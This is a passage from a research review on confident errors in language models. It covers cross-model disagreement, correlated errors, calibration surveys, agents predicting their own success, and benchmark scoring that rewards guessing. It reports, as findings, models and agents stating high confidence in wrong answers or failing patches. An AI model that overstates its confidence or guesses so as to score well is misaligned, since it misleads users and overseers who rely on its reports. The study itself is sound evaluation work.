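In the most relevant test for confident errors, Hamidieh and colleagues pooled all the tasks and took the 5 per cent of answers with the lowest spread within a single model. Among these, models disagreed with each other significantly more on wrong answers than on right ones. The paper plots this result but gives no AUROC or error rate, so it's unclear how many of these errors a filter based on disagreement would catch. Pooling could also exaggerate the difference, because tasks differ in difficulty and in how alike the models' answers are, but the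 same pattern appeared within each task among the third of answers with the lowest spread.

This result is relevant to a rule from earlier work that limits the use of a second model. The rule consults the second model only when the first model's own spread is moderate. When the spread is low, it accepts the first model's answer, so confident errors go unchecked.

### When disagreement misleads

Disagreement between models is a good sign of error when correct models give similar answers and incorrect models give different ones. Across the tasks, the AUROC of disagreement rose with the overlap between the questions that different models got right (a correlation of 0.72). It was lower on tasks where models succeeded on different questions, because a correct model is then often compared with models that are wrong, and the disagreement makes its answer look like an error.

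Llama's results on GSM8K show this. Llama solved 69 per cent of the problems, while Mistral solved 35 per cent and Gemma 39 per cent. Adding disagreement lowered Llama's AUROC from 0.727 to 0.626. The disagreement term alone scored 0.346, which means it tended to rank Llama's correct answers as more uncertain than its wrong ones. Adding disagreement lowered Llama's AUROC on five of the ten tasks, a higher count than for any other model. Weighting the comparison models by accuracy might help, but the study weighted them equally.

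GSM8K should suit the method, because each problem has only one correct number. The average gain may be small because the method measures the similarity of whole worked solutions, which can share most of their wording and still end in different numbers. Comparing only the final numbers would be a fairer test. For Mistral, a single-model method called SelfCheckGPT reached 0.77 on these problems, against 0.61 for the sum.

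The sum also performed poorly on TruthfulQA. Its AUROC was only 0.56, and filtering by it left lower accuracy than filtering by the model's own spread. Hamidieh and colleagues attribute this to open-ended questions with many valid answers, for which different wordings look like disagreement. Another possible explanation is that several models have learned the same misconceptions.

### A decision-tree model as the second opinion

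A comparison model does not have to be a language model. *LLM Doesn't Know What It Doesn't Know* (Dasula, Desikan and Srivastava, 2026) compares Qwen 2.5 7B with XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, on predicting acute kidney injury from hospital records. XGBoost was trained on 8,000 admissions, and both models then made predictions for 300 others. In this paper, "attribution" means the weight a model gives to each input feature, such as a laboratory value.

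The comparison uses each model's ranking of its five most important features. XGBoost's ranking came from SHAP, a standard method that calculates how much each feature moved the prediction. Qwen's came from its own written output, which may not reflect how it reached its answer. The disagreement score is $1-\tau$, where $\tau$ is Kendall's rank correlation, so it runs from 0 for identical rankings to 2 for opposite ones.

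With only the patient's data in the prompt, Qwen identified none of the kidney injury cases and its accuracy was 49 per cent, the same as a model that always predicts "no injury". Qwen's average stated confidence was 0.856. With four solved examples, accuracy rose to 68 per cent and stated confidence to 0.937, but the confidence was the same for right and wrong predictions.

Adding XGBoost's top features to the examples raised accuracy to 75 per cent and cut the disagreement score from 1.40 to 0.38. However, the comparison was no longer an independent check, because the model's input now included XGBoost's ranking. The model's top feature matched XGBoost's 82 per cent of the time.

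Dasula and colleagues therefore trained a second XGBoost model, on the version without this help, to predict whether Qwen was right. Its inputs were the disagreement score, related measures of overlap, and the confidence of both Qwen and the first XGBoost model. This reliability estimate had an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.53 for Qwen's stated confidence, and the expected calibration error fell from 0.254 to 0.080. They don't report how well the estimate works without the feature rankings, so the first XGBoost model's confidence may account for much of the gain. The estimate also needs patients with known outcomes for training.

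In this study, Qwen was wrong on 95 of the 300 patients. Checking for disagreement with XGBoost would have flagged 51 of those errors, because XGBoost gave the other, correct answer. Both models made the same wrong prediction on the remaining 44, whereas about 17 shared errors would be expected if their errors were unrelated. The two models have almost nothing in common in design or training, so the excess probably comes from patients whose records are misleading. Comparing models cannot catch errors of that kind, however different the models are.

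### How often language models share errors

Language models resemble one another much more than they resemble XGBoost, since their developers train them on many of the same texts. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. When both models were wrong, they chose the same option 42 per cent of the time among 349 models on one leaderboard, and 60 per cent among 71 models on the other. Random choice among the wrong options would give 13 and 33 per cent.

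Random choice is a lenient baseline, because some wrong options are more plausible than others and models favour certain option letters. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, found that GPT-4.1 and its smaller version chose option D only about 15 per cent of the time, even after the options were reshuffled. Ding therefore used a stricter baseline that preserves how often each model picks each letter when it answers wrongly. The test compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 graduate-level science questions from the GPQA Diamond benchmark.

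| Models compared | Both wrong | Same wrong option | Expected from letter habits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 questions | 67% | 31% |
| GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 questions | 71% | 38% |
| GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 questions | 50% | 27% |

The first two differences are statistically significant and the third is not. The numbers are small but directly relevant to confident errors, because both companies' models gave these shared wrong answers consistently. On average, GPT-4.1 repeated its answer in about 85 per cent of samples and the Claude models in about 78 per cent. Anyone who checked GPT-4.1 against Claude on these questions would have found two confident models agreeing on a wrong answer. However, some of the questions may be faulty. For example, all four models answered D to a question whose official answer is B.

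More accurate models share more of their errors. Kim and colleagues estimated from a regression on the second leaderboard that two average models from different companies give the same wrong answer to 60 per cent of the questions they both get wrong. The figure rises to 74 per cent when both models are one standard deviation more accurate. Coming from the same company added only 2 percentage points on that leaderboard and 7 on the other. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend with a measure that corrects for the agreement expected from accuracy alone.

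Faulty questions may explain part of this trend. They accounted for most of the errors that strong models made on SVAMP. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) tested 37 models on the benchmark MMLU-Pro and found 160 questions that all of them got wrong. On seven of these, at least 36 models chose the same wrong option out of nine. Such strong agreement suggests an error in the answer key at least as much as a misconception shared by the models.

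Whether models share an error also depends on the type of error. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) studied code in which models referred to things that don't exist in the programming language Rust. Fifty-five per cent of the invented module names came from more than one model, compared with 25 per cent of the other inventions. The paper suggests that gaps in the training data lead different models to make the same mistakes about modules, while the other errors depend more on context. A second model would therefore be a weaker check on module names than on the rest of the code.

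Shared errors also limit what a developer gains by adding more models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, examined ten language models that acted as judges of other models' output. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21. With the usual formula for correlated measurements, $n$ judges with an average correlation of $\rho$ are worth

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

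independent ones. Ten judges with a correlation of 0.21 are worth about 3.5, which is the figure Hossain and colleagues report. The formula also implies a ceiling of $1/\rho$, so no number of such judges would be worth more than about 4.8. The correlation was higher among the most accurate judges, including those from different companies.

### Taking a vote and raising a flag

Defenders of cross-model comparison reply that partly shared errors are still partly independent. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) supports this with an experiment in which Qwen3-235B wrote 12 candidate solutions to each problem and the consensus of several models was used to choose one. On all seven benchmarks, this method was more accurate than Qwen's own majority vote, by 0.5 to 20 percentage points. The paper attributes the gain to differences between the models' errors, but it also measures a floor of shared errors that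 consensus can't remove.

A benchmark of legal questions, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), gave the opposite result. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent. The two findings are compatible, since a vote that counts weak and strong models equally can easily do worse than the strongest model.

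Disagreement between models can signal an error even when too few of them are right to win a majority vote. The best of the 15 models failed on 9.5 per cent of the legal questions, but all 15 failed on only 1.6 per cent. Some other model therefore had the right answer for about five in six of the best model's errors.

Disagreement that reveals an error is hard to distinguish from ordinary noise. If 13 of the other 14 models repeat the tested model's error and one gives the right answer, the disagreement score is 1/14, or 0.07. The score is also 0.07 when the tested model is right and only the weakest of the others is wrong. A threshold low enough to catch the error therefore also rejects many right answers.

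The 60 per cent that Kim and colleagues report covers only questions that both models get wrong, so it is not the share of one model's errors that a second model would miss. Suppose the second model is wrong on half of the questions that the first gets wrong, and gives the same wrong answer on 60 per cent of those. It then repeats 30 per cent of the first model's errors and disagrees with the other 70 per cent. The share of the first model's errors that the second repeats is the figure to measure when choosing a comparison model. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a similar measure. It pairs sampled answers from two models and, among the pairs with at least one wrong answer, counts how many have the same wrong answer from both models.

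### Choosing and paying for comparison models

Hamidieh and colleagues set three conditions for the comparison models. They should cover a range of plausible answers, they shouldn't be near-copies of the tested model, and stronger models should count for more unless all are about equally good. The team used models of similar size from different companies. Hamidieh says in *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models*, MIT EECS's own account of the work, that they tried many approaches that were more complex, but this simple one worked best. They also tried comparing the tested model with copies made by adding random noise to its parameters. This helped less, as one would expect if the copies keep most of the original's mistakes.

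A few comparison models are enough. With Mistral as the tested model, a single comparison model improved error detection over using only the spread of Mistral's own answers, and adding a second usually brought the largest further gain. On TriviaQA, even a comparison model less than half Mistral's size helped, though larger ones helped more. Small models also improved error detection for the much larger Qwen2.5-32B. The models in these experiments date from early 2025 or before, and stronger models were found to share more errors, so it is uncertain how far the gains carry over to the strongest current models.

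Using several models adds more to the time and memory required than to the amount of text generated. On one graphics processor, generating ten answers from a single model took 244 seconds on TriviaQA, while generating two answers from each of five models took 392 seconds, mostly because the processor had to load each model in turn. With five processors in parallel, the time fell to about 78 seconds. Using the models through their developers' online services avoids the loading but requires sending each question, and any private data in it, to several companies.

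Comparing models may also take fewer answers in total than sampling one model repeatedly. On TriviaQA, 20 answers from the tested model gave an AUROC between 0.71 and 0.84, while one answer from each of five models gave between 0.84 and 0.93. Comparing models probably does work better, but the size of the gain is less certain. With two answers per model, the paper reports an AUROC of 0.87 for Llama in this test but 0.78 in its main results, for what appears to be the same setting.

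Two methods use less computation by having the second model read the first model's answer instead of writing its own. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) measures the second model's perplexity on the answer, which rises as the model gives the answer's tokens lower probabilities. If each token gets a probability of 0.95, the perplexity is 1.05, and if each gets 0.05, it is 20. This takes one pass through the text and requires no known answers. A likely weakness is that unusual wording can raise the perplexity of a correct answer.

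*Probability is Not Enough* (2026) applies the idea to long reasoning. Two models process the same written solution, and at each position the method compares the probabilities $P$ and $Q$ that they give to the next token, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q)=H\!\left(\tfrac{P+Q}{2}\right)-\tfrac{1}{2}\big(H(P)+H(Q)\big)$$

The divergence is 0 when the two models make the same prediction and reaches its maximum of 1 bit when, for example, one is certain of "3" and the other of "4". The score is the number of positions where the divergence exceeds a threshold. If the tested model does not reveal its probabilities, the method can compare two outside models from one family instead, assuming that their disagreements are just as informative about the tested model's reasoning. The amount of disagreement varies between model families, so the threshold has to be set separately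 for each family on a small validation set.

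## Surveys of current models and agents

Most of the models in the experiments described so far are small or date from early 2025 or before. Surveys that put the same questions to a range of newer models give a better idea of how often wrong answers now come with high confidence. Independent surveys matter because, as noted earlier, developers' reports on recent models tend to leave out calibration figures.

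The surveys measure confidence in two ways. A few use the model's probabilities or the spread of its repeated answers, which is close to measuring total uncertainty. Most ask the model how sure it is, but a model that states high confidence in a wrong answer may still give varying answers when asked again.

### Probabilities and repeated answers

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Calibration in Large Language Model Long-Form Question Answering* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent survey of the first kind. Its first experiment used multiple-choice questions and took the probability of the chosen letter as the model's confidence. It compared base models, which have only learned to continue text, with versions tuned to follow instructions or reason at length.

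In most model families, the instruction-tuned version put nearly all its probability on a single answer letter, though some Mistral models did not. Müller and colleagues call this polarisation and distinguish it from overconfidence. A polarised model can be well calibrated and still assign much the same confidence to right and wrong answers. Tomov and colleagues found a similar concentration of probability in free-text answers.

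The comparison with base models needs some caution because, with the survey's prompt, they put on average only 24 per cent of their probability on the four letters, against 99 per cent for instruction-tuned models. Müller and colleagues rescaled the letters' probabilities to sum to one, so the good calibration of base models describes their preferences among the letters, not their ability to do the task.

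The effects of reasoning training varied by developer. OpenAI's gpt-oss models and Mistral's Magistral were polarised, while the DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 reasoning models spread their probability more widely and were better calibrated. Müller and colleagues suspect that differences in training methods are the cause, but they can't check because the companies don't disclose their methods.

The probability of the answer letter is also a doubtful measure of confidence for any model that reasons first. Once the written reasoning ends with "so the answer should be C", the letter C is almost certain to follow, however shaky the reasoning was. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* and moved their analysis of token probabilities to an appendix. Sampling the whole response several times avoids the problem, because the reasoning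 in each sample can lead to a different letter.

In their second experiment, Müller and colleagues tested four confidence scores on 685,000 long answers from 12 instruction-tuned and reasoning models. They took 250 questions from each of eight sets, covering school and graduate science, general knowledge and arithmetic, and drew ten answers per prompt.

| Score | How it works | Relation to correctness |
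|---|---|---|
| Answer frequency | Share of the ten samples that agree with the answer | Strong, on both multiple-choice and arithmetic questions |
| Stated confidence | The model gives a probability that its answer is right | None in instruction-tuned models, some in reasoning models, mainly gpt-oss on hard questions |
| P(True) | Probability of "True" when the model judges its own answer | None, with scores near 1 in several models |
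| Claim-conditioned probability | Multiplies a consistency score for every token | None, because the product shrinks towards zero in long answers |

The last score fails because it multiplies the token scores, so a 500-token answer that scores 0.99 on every token gets a confidence of 0.7 per cent, whether it is right or wrong.

The result for answer frequency is encouraging for filters based on total uncertainty, since both measure how far repeated answers agree. The survey reports that answers were more often correct on arithmetic when they agreed, and SVAMP was one of its three arithmetic sets. In the SVAMP experiment, however, Gemma-2-9B-it was wrong more often when its answers agreed. This reversal is therefore probably due to that model or that selection of problems, and not to arithmetic in general.

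The survey doesn't show how many errors a filter on agreement would miss, because it mostly reports calibration plots and doesn't count the wrong answers on which all ten samples agreed. The multiple-choice part also made high agreement easier to reach, because it had the models judge each option separately as correct or incorrect, to avoid bias from the order of the options. A model that rejected all four options every time would be right about three of them, with perfect agreement.

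Müller and colleagues also warn against relying on expected calibration error (ECE) alone. Suppose a model reports 0.99 confidence in every answer. Its ECE is 0.04 if it is right 95 per cent of the time and 0.39 if it is right 60 per cent of the time, but in both cases its confidence is useless for finding the errors. A low ECE on an easy benchmark can therefore hide confident errors.

### Stated confidence on hard and easy questions

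Michael and colleagues asked 11 models, including GPT-4o, GPT-o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, for a probability with each answer. Over all questions, average confidence was 88 per cent and average accuracy was 79 per cent. The size of the gap depends on the mix of questions. With the six question sets weighted equally, confidence was about 80 per cent and accuracy about 73 per cent.

| Question set | Average stated confidence | Average accuracy |
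|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles from a law-school test | 84% | 59% |
| Judging supplied answers, about half of them false | 69% | 52% |
| True-or-false trivia | 92% | 82% |
| Predicting age at death | 61% | 53% |
| Science trivia | 91% | 96% |
| Reading comprehension | 82% | 94% |

(In the second row, accuracy is the share of supplied answers that were true.)

The models were overconfident on the harder sets and underconfident on the two easiest. Psychologists call the same pattern in people the hard–easy effect. It arises when confidence changes less with difficulty than accuracy does.

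The average for the logic puzzles combines two groups of models. GPT-o3, DeepSeek-R1 and both Gemini models solved over 95 per cent of the puzzles, while the other seven models solved between 29 and 45 per cent. GPT-4o was right 36 per cent of the time with an average confidence of 86 per cent, whereas GPT-o3 was right 97 per cent of the time with an average confidence of 82 per cent. A model's overconfidence on a task thus strongly indicates whether the task is hard for that model. These figures are based on only 86 of the original 230 puzzles, because Michael and colleagues excluded any puzzle for which a model gave no usable response.

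LifeEval varies the difficulty of a question without changing its type. A model is given an American's sex and current age, guesses the age at death, and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The true probability is calculated from US life tables. For a margin of one year, the models' average stated probability was 34.2 per cent, and the true probability was 9.6 per cent. For a margin of 20 years, they stated 80.5 per cent, and the true probability was 92.0 per cent. Stated confidence therefore rose by only 46 percentage points from the narrowest margin to the widest, while the true probability rose by 82.

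Reasoning models did much better on this test. Their stated confidence had an average correlation of 0.94 with the true probability, against 0.48 for the other models. Claude Haiku 3 was at the other extreme. Its overconfidence rose by almost a full point for each point of added difficulty, so its stated confidence hardly changed with difficulty.

Some of the reasoning models may have memorised the life tables. An automated check found clear use of specific table values in about 71 per cent of the responses from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in half of those from GPT-o3. It found almost none in Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4, whose expected calibration error on LifeEval was still only 0.040 and 0.063. Stated confidence can therefore be informative without memorised tables, at least when the prompt makes the difficulty plain, as when it sets a margin of one year rather than 20.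 A trivia question contains no similar cue that the model has learned a false answer.

### Longer reasoning and wrong answers

Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Reasoning about Uncertainty* that four reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini, often stated more than 85 per cent confidence even when they were wrong. They then ran those two models at low, medium and high reasoning effort to test how more reasoning affects a single model's confidence, which the comparison between reasoning and chat models doesn't show.

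On average, longer reasoning improved both accuracy and calibration. On the graduate-level science questions of GPQA, going from low to high effort raised accuracy by 10.8 per cent and lowered ECE by 5.5 per cent. If both figures are percentage points and the models were overconfident throughout, their average confidence rose by about 5 points, and calibration improved only because accuracy rose faster.

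On SimpleQA's short factual questions, extra reasoning raised accuracy slightly but raised ECE much more. This makes sense, because reasoning can improve a model's answer to a physics question but can't supply a date the model never learned. In an example from Mei and colleagues, a model was asked for the year in which the artist Jasper Johns commissioned a splash piece from Richard Serra. It reasoned from the two artists' biographies to 1961, when the right answer was 1969, and gave 75 per cent confidence.

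Mei and colleagues also found that the models became more confident in their wrong answers as reasoning effort rose, which they attribute to models reinforcing a mistaken line of thought. Selection could produce part of this increase. Suppose a model has ten wrong answers, five at 60 per cent confidence and five at 90. If extra reasoning corrects the first five, average confidence in the remaining wrong answers rises from 75 to 90 per cent, even though the model is no more confident in any of them. Selection can't explain much of the increase on SimpleQA, where few answers changed from wrong to right. Following the same questions through all three levels of effort would distinguish between the two explanations.

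The evidence on reasoning is mixed. It helps when a model can work out the answer, but can make matters worse when the model lacks a fact. The experiment tested only two models, both from early 2025, so it can't show how common this harm is in current systems.

### Facts from eleven language groups

*MSQA* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test of missing knowledge. Native speakers wrote its 1,064 questions in languages including Thai, Korean, Portuguese and Russian, using local sources on history, customs and expressions. Each question has one short answer. The main test put each question five times to each of 21 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

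Most of the models that Chen and colleagues checked for calibration were right only 20 to 50 per cent of the time when their stated confidence was above 90 per cent. Expected calibration error was 34.1 points for GPT-5.2, 58.9 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 68.2 for Qwen3-Next. Chen and colleagues describe GPT-5.2 as reasonably calibrated, but this is true only relative to the other models.

These figures overstate the problem for ordinary use, because the benchmark over-represents questions that models get wrong. Its makers tested the questions on three models. If a model answered a question correctly in more than three of five runs, the question went to human reviewers, who could revise or replace it. A model's confidence is therefore more likely to be misplaced on this benchmark than on a random set of questions about the same cultures.

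The ECE of 39.1 points that Chen and colleagues report for Gemini 3.1 Pro is also puzzling. The model answered 67.9 per cent of questions correctly in the main test, so even if it had claimed 100 per cent confidence every time, its ECE would have been only 32.1 points. Either the model was underconfident on some questions, which doesn't fit their account of general overconfidence, or the calibration test used different questions or scoring from the main test. The second explanation seems more likely, because their web search test also gives a much lower accuracy for DeepSeek-V3.2 (18.5 per cent) than the main test does (39.0 per cent).

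Chen and colleagues also drew up to 32 answers per question and compared the best with the worst. For models with partial knowledge the gap was wide, so many questions received both right and wrong answers. The spread of those answers would have shown the uncertainty even though the stated confidence did not. On other questions, even the best of 32 answers was usually wrong. A model might have repeated one false answer or given many different ones, and the published scores don't distinguish the two. The share of MSQA errors that total uncertainty would miss is therefore unknown, but probably smaller than the stated confidences suggest.

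### Agents that predict their own success

An agent is a model that uses tools, such as a file editor or a command line, to complete a task in many steps. A user who delegates a task to an agent needs to know whether the whole task will succeed, and the uncertainty of any single answer cannot show that. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, using 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software problems whose solutions change about four files on average.

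For each task, one agent wrote a patch and a second agent, built on the same model, estimated the chance of success. The second agent could read the code but not run it. It gave one estimate before work started and another after seeing the finished patch.

| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate before | Average estimate after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
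| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Across all models and methods, 62 per cent of the predictions on failed tasks gave a chance of success of 0.7 or higher. Only 11 per cent of the predictions on solved tasks were below 0.3. Since the agents failed on nearly three-quarters of the tasks, roughly 45 per cent of all predictions were high and wrong.

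The estimates also separated failures from successes poorly. In all three models, the estimate made before the work ranked the tasks slightly better than the one made after seeing the patch. One agent estimated a 45 per cent chance of success for a change to a web browser, because the work required knowing the exact name of a setting. After seeing a plausible patch, the reviewing agent estimated 82 per cent, but the patch failed. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a finished patch draws attention to how reasonable it looks and away from what could go wrong. With 100 tasks, however, the differences in AUROC are too small to rule out chance. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the 95 per cent interval runs from 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and from 0.46 to 0.70 after it.

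Asking a second company's model would not have solved the problem. In 87 per cent of cases, the three models agreed before the work started on whether a task would succeed, but only 13 per cent of those shared predictions were right. They agreed mainly because all three expected to succeed on almost every task. When Kaddour and colleagues told the reviewing agents to look for bugs first, agreement fell to 44 per cent, and 38 per cent of the shared predictions were right.

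Results are better on easier tasks. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to predict their success on 1,140 short Python tasks before attempting them. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at ranking the tasks they could do above those they couldn't. Newer and more capable models were generally no better at this, but among the Claude models, the stronger ones were less overconfident and appeared to rank tasks better, as measured by AUROC.

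A second experiment by Barkan and colleagues showed the financial cost of overconfidence. They offered a model nine coding jobs in a row, and the model earned $1 for each success and lost $1 for each failure. They chose the jobs so that the model could do half of them. A model that accepts every job would therefore earn nothing on average, while one that accepts only the jobs it can do would average 50 cents per job offered.

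GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many jobs and made almost no profit, even though its earlier failures were still in the conversation. Claude Sonnet 3.5 cut its acceptance rate to about half by the fifth job and became profitable. It didn't get better at predicting which jobs it could do, and its stated confidence fell much less than its acceptance rate. All the models made roughly rational decisions given the probabilities they stated, so the losses came from overestimated probabilities.

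The two studies found different patterns during long tasks. In Barkan and colleagues' third experiment, ten models worked on 500 software tasks and estimated their chance of success after every step. The Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked. In Kaddour and colleagues' study, estimates fell during the work in 97 per cent of cases for Claude Opus 4.5 and 71 per cent for GPT-5.2-Codex.

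The source of the estimates may explain the difference. Barkan and colleagues asked the model doing the work, whereas Kaddour and colleagues asked a separate agent and prompted it to look for signs of confusion. The change in the estimates did not help much in either study. The separate agent's estimates fell by about as much on tasks that succeeded as on tasks that failed, and only four of the ten models that Barkan and colleagues tested ranked their tasks significantly better at the end than at the start.

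Neither study measured total uncertainty, which would require running the same agent on the same task several times and checking whether the patches fail in the same way.

### Do training and scoring reward guessing?

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) offers a general explanation for such results, part of which concerns pretraining. Some facts, such as the birthdays of little-known people, follow no pattern, and a model that has seen such a fact only once can hardly tell it from a plausible falsehood. If a fifth of these facts appear only once in the training text, a base model should get at least about a fifth of them wrong.

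The rest of the explanation concerns scoring. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with any chance of being right then scores better on average than an admission of ignorance, so developers who optimise for these benchmarks end up with models that guess. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in the question and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for each error. A guess with probability $p$ of being right is then worth

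$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

points on average, which is positive only if $p$ is greater than $t$. With a threshold of 75 per cent, an error costs three points.

The MSQA results depend heavily on the scoring rule. Chen and colleagues rank models by a score meant to penalise both wrong answers and excessive abstention. If $C$ is the share of questions answered correctly and $N$ the share with a non-committal reply, their score simplifies to $F = 2C/(2-N)$. Replacing a non-committal reply with a guess therefore raises the expected score whenever the guess has more than an $F/2$ chance of being right. For Claude Opus 4.7, this threshold is 24.5 per cent. The last column of the table instead uses Kalai and colleagues' rule with a threshold of 50 per cent, which deducts one point per error.

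| Model | Right | Non-committal | Wrong | MSQA score | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.9% | 2.6% | 29.6% | 68.7 | 38.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.1% | 1.7% | 43.2% | 55.6 | 11.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.1% | 17.8% | 34.1% | 52.8 | 14.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 50.4% | 1.6% | 48.0% | 50.8 | 2.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.5% | 38.8% | 21.7% | 49.0 | 17.8 |

Claude Opus 4.7 gave the fewest wrong answers of all 21 models but ranked seventh on the benchmark's own score, below its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, which abstained less and made more errors. Deducting a point per error would put Opus 4.7 second. A developer who wanted a higher rank on the benchmark's own score would have a reason to make the model guess more.

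A high rate of non-committal replies doesn't prove that a model can distinguish the questions it can answer from those it can't. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 11.3 on the Chinese questions, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 43.9. The newer model is unlikely to have lost that much knowledge, so it may have declined many Chinese questions that it could have answered.

Incentives to guess probably explain part of the overconfidence. They explain why a model answers when it is unsure, but not why it then claims to be 90 per cent sure, since it could guess and state 30 per cent. Michael and colleagues suggest that people who rate answers during training may also contribute by preferring confident ones. Scoring also can't explain the differences between developers, since companies compete on many of the same benchmarks, yet GPT-5.5 was non-committal on 1.7 per cent of the MSQA questions and Claude Opus 4.7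 on 38.8 per cent.

The account is weakest for confident errors in the strict sense. A penalty for wrong answers teaches a model to abstain when its probability is spread over several answers, but a filter on total uncertainty can already catch many of those cases. If the model must be at least 75 per cent confident to answer, it would still give a false answer to which it assigns 95 per cent probability, unless training also changed that probability.

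Surveys can't show which of these causes matters most, because the models they compare differ in size, data and training. The pairs of base and instruction-tuned models in Müller and colleagues' survey come closest to a controlled comparison, since the two models in each pair share most of their early training. This comparison makes instruction tuning a likely cause of polarisation, but doesn't show whether the scoring, the human ratings or the example answers used in tuning produced it. Testing that would require training copies of one base model that differ in only one of these three.

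## Calibrating confidence before deployment

Surveys report averages over benchmarks, but a developer about to use one model for one task needs to know how often that model is wrong when its answers agree with each other. The uncertainty score can't measure this, so someone has to check the answers.

The experiments described so far suggest this order of work:

1. Collect a development set for each task, from real users' questions if possible, and establish the right answers.
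2. Run the model exactly as it will run in use, and plot error rate against total uncertainty.
3. Count the errors in the least uncertain band.
4. Test total uncertainty, its components and cross-model disagreement as separate scores.
5. Choose a threshold from the risk–coverage curve, and check it on questions that played no part in the choice.
6. Repeat the whole process after any change of model, prompt or users.

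Yang and colleagues tested calibration by correlating uncertainty scores with error. This is only a partial test, because a correlation summarises the full range of scores, while the errors that a filter misses all have low scores.

### Errors in the least uncertain band

Suppose a developer labels 1,000 questions and samples ten answers to each. For 400 of the questions, all ten answers agree, but the agreed answer is wrong for 60 of them. The confidence reported when all ten answers agree should therefore be 340/400, or 85 per cent. The table adds invented figures for the other 600 questions.

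| Agreement among ten samples | Questions | Wrong | Error rate in the band | Coverage if the filter accepts this band and those above | Error rate among accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All agree | 400 | 60 | 15% | 40% | 15% |
| Most agree | 350 | 105 | 30% | 75% | 22% |
| Widely spread | 250 | 125 | 50% | 100% | 29% |

Total uncertainty has an AUROC of about 0.68 here if each band counts as one score, which is close to the values in several of the experiments. Yet a developer who can tolerate only 10 per cent errors cannot set a strict enough threshold, because the entropy of unanimous samples is already zero. Drawing 50 samples instead of ten would move some questions out of the unanimous band, but not those on which the model always repeats its mistake.

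A different score might divide the 400 further. Say a second company's model disagrees with the first on 60 of them, and 36 of those 60 are errors. Withholding the 60 leaves 340 answers with 24 errors, or 7 per cent, but also withholds 24 right answers. It therefore helps to test each score within the least uncertain band as well as over the whole set. If the ten samples all came from one prompt, varying the wording or the names of objects could also divide the band. The labels are then needed to check whether more variation indicates more errors or fewer, since more variation between wordings went with fewer errors in the picture task.

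### How much a clean sample proves

A band with no errors at all is weaker evidence than it looks. If the true error rate is $p$, the chance that 100 independent answers contain no error is $(1-p)^{100}$. Setting this chance to 5 per cent gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95 per cent confidence:

$$p = 1-0.05^{1/100}\approx 0.03$$

After a hundred right answers in a row, the error rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent. With one error in the hundred, that upper limit rises to 4.7 per cent. Showing that the rate is below 1 per cent takes 299 answers without an error, and showing that it is below 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000. In the worked example, 60 errors in 400 answers give a 95 per cent interval of roughly 12 to 19 per cent for the error rate, so answers marked "85 per cent confident" could be right between 81 and 88 per cent of the time.

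These figures apply only if the developer sampled the questions independently from the population of questions that users will ask, and fixed the threshold before testing it on them. Ten rewordings of one question don't count as ten independent questions. If the developer tries twenty thresholds and keeps the best, that threshold probably did well partly by luck, so the developer needs to check its error rate on new questions.

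Uncertainty scores don't require labels, so the developer can save money by scoring a large pool of questions first and then paying for labels mainly in the least uncertain band. If 40 per cent of questions fall in that band, getting 299 labelled questions there takes about 750 labels when sampling from the whole pool at random, but only 299 when sampling from the band. The other bands still need some labels, and the developer has to weight each band by its real share of questions when combining them into a risk–coverage curve.

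### What recalibration can change

Recalibration replaces a model's raw confidence score with the accuracy measured on answers with that score. If the model in the example had stated 97 per cent confidence for all 400 unanimous answers, the developer would report 85 per cent instead. This can change the decision to act on an answer. If a wrong answer loses ten times as much money as a right one earns, acting is profitable on average at 97 per cent confidence but loses money at 85 per cent.

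The correction fixes only the average confidence. It does not help anyone find the errors, because the 340 right answers and the 60 wrong ones all get the same 85 per cent. A strictly increasing map from score to confidence keeps every answer in the same order, so it leaves the AUROC and the risk–coverage curve unchanged.

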